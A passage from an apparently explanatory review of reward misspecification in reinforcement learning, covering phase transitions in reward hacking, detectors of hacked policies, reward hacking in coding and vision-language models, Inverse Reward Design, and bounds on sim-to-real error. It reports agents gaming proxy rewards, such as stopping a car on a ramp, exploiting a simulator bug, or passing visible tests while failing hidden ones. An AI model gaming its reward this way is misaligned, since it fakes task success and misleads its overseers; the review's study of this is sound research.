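The traffic task came from an earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed proxies, in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. The true reward fell for five of the proxies. For four of these, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, a drop they call a phase transition.

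In one traffic simulation, smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but it also lengthened the average journey because the stopped car never reached its destination.

Finer control and longer training also counted as greater capability. With the network size fixed, finer control of the car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training eventually had a similar effect. But under another proxy in that game, which rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. Some agents found a simulator bug that held their plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive without doing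 anything.

Whether a policy counts as reward hacking also depends on which reward the researchers call true. In Pan and colleagues' diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was cost. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true reward and used a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin.

Pan and colleagues found that hacking occurred even where the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation. The correlation was negative only in the merging task. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation in human-like driving, where higher speeds went with shorter journeys, so the correlation depends on whose driving the researchers measure.

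A sudden change is hard to predict from smaller networks, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. They measured how often a detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and each of the three detectors they report scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

No later study seems to repeat this comparison of network sizes in control tasks. The closest result is from Jaeger and colleagues, who found that larger training batches made a simulated car drive worse. However, the training algorithm partly caused the decline, so the larger batches did not simply produce a more capable optimiser.

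Recent evidence is mixed on whether stronger or larger language models hack their rewards less. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but no model closed the gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models that process images and text, but even with an improved reward, the rate was still 11.9 percent at 32 billion parameters. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), however, hacking on coding tasks appeared only above a certain model size. None of these experiments shows whether a larger vision-language-action model would hack its reward more or less.

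### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular places in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those places. In their example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava.

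The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward a robot earns in the training environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. There was no lava in training, so the designer was equally likely to write this reward whether the true reward penalises lava or ignores it. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

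It also needs a cautious way to use that uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes seven. The robot considers it equally likely that lava is worth −5, 0 or 5 points. (These numbers are invented.)

| Route | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
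| Across the lava | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot chooses the route with the best worst-case reward, so it takes a detour around the lava that a robot maximising average reward would cross.

The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the test maps also contained 5 percent lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when its inputs identified each kind of terrain. It also did well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and the designer had not defined lava. It did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, so the robot had more trouble inferring which rewards could explain the designer's choice.

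The same method handled a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, if a designer had rewarded cups on red placemats, and the mark was always on a red placemat, the robot would consider a reward for the mark just as plausible.

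A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer when it is unsure. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. Inferring that reward requires solving a planning problem, which is hard outside a small grid. However, unlike minimax regret training, the method does not need the written reward to be correct in unusual situations.

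### When the simulated physics is wrong too

Most of these results compare two rewards in a single environment, so they address only the part of the gap between simulation and hardware that comes from the proxy reward. For example, in a simulator where cups cannot tip over, a checker that tests only a cup's position gives every policy the same score as one that also requires the cup to be upright, so the two rewards are unhackable. They become hackable in a real kitchen, where cups can tip over.

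The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, described earlier for learned simulators, also covers policies scored by a proxy reward in simulation and by the true reward on hardware. The paper applies the theorem separately to wrong rewards and wrong dynamics, but with the same exceptions it holds for any two ways of scoring policies by expected return. The paper also shows that any case of exploiting wrong dynamics can be rewritten as reward hacking, though the reverse is not always possible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly calls the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments fuzzy, since together they specify the task.

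The paper's guarantee for short horizons is demanding. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of dynamics assign to any set of next states. The two cannot rank a pair of policies in opposite orders by more than ε each if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is roughly the number of steps that matter. If two seconds matter for a robot that acts 50 times a second, that is 100 steps. To rule out reversals larger than 1 percent of the maximum return (ε = 1), δ would then have to be below 1 in 10,000. But if two deterministic simulators predict positions for a cup that differ by a millimetre, δ is 1, so the guarantee is of little use for contact between solid objects. It also assumes that the reward is correct.

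Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, allow both to be wrong. For a policy trained in a learned simulator with a learned reward, they prove that

error in return ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + C × e_P

where e_R is the largest error in the reward, e_P is the largest error in the predicted next state, and C depends on how strongly the dynamics, the reward and the policy react to small differences. The inequality held in all 525 of their test cases, but the limit was typically about 65 times the actual error.

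The bound would be even looser for a reward that a robot can hack. If a checker gives 1 to a toppled cup that deserves 0, e_R is 1, and the bound's first term alone equals the highest possible return. The proof also requires γL(1 + K) < 1, where L and K are the largest factors by which the dynamics and the policy, respectively, can magnify a small difference. L is at least 1 if an object stays where the robot puts it. With γ = 0.99, the robot's commands could then vary only about 1 percent as much as the states they respond to, which rules out most useful control.

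Other recent work differs in whether it allows for errors in the reward. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) assumes that simulation and reality share the same reward and differ only in their dynamics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) mostly makes the same assumption, but outlines an extension that learns both the reward and the dynamics and looks for situations where either is inaccurate. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library, lets researchers test policies under changed dynamics and under noisy or biased rewards.

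Learning the reward from demonstrations does not avoid the problem, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward inferred under one set of dynamics can be badly wrong under another, even a very similar one. Good performance under new dynamics also does not prove that the reward is correct. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods performed about equally well under new dynamics, although one had recovered the original reward noticeably less accurately.
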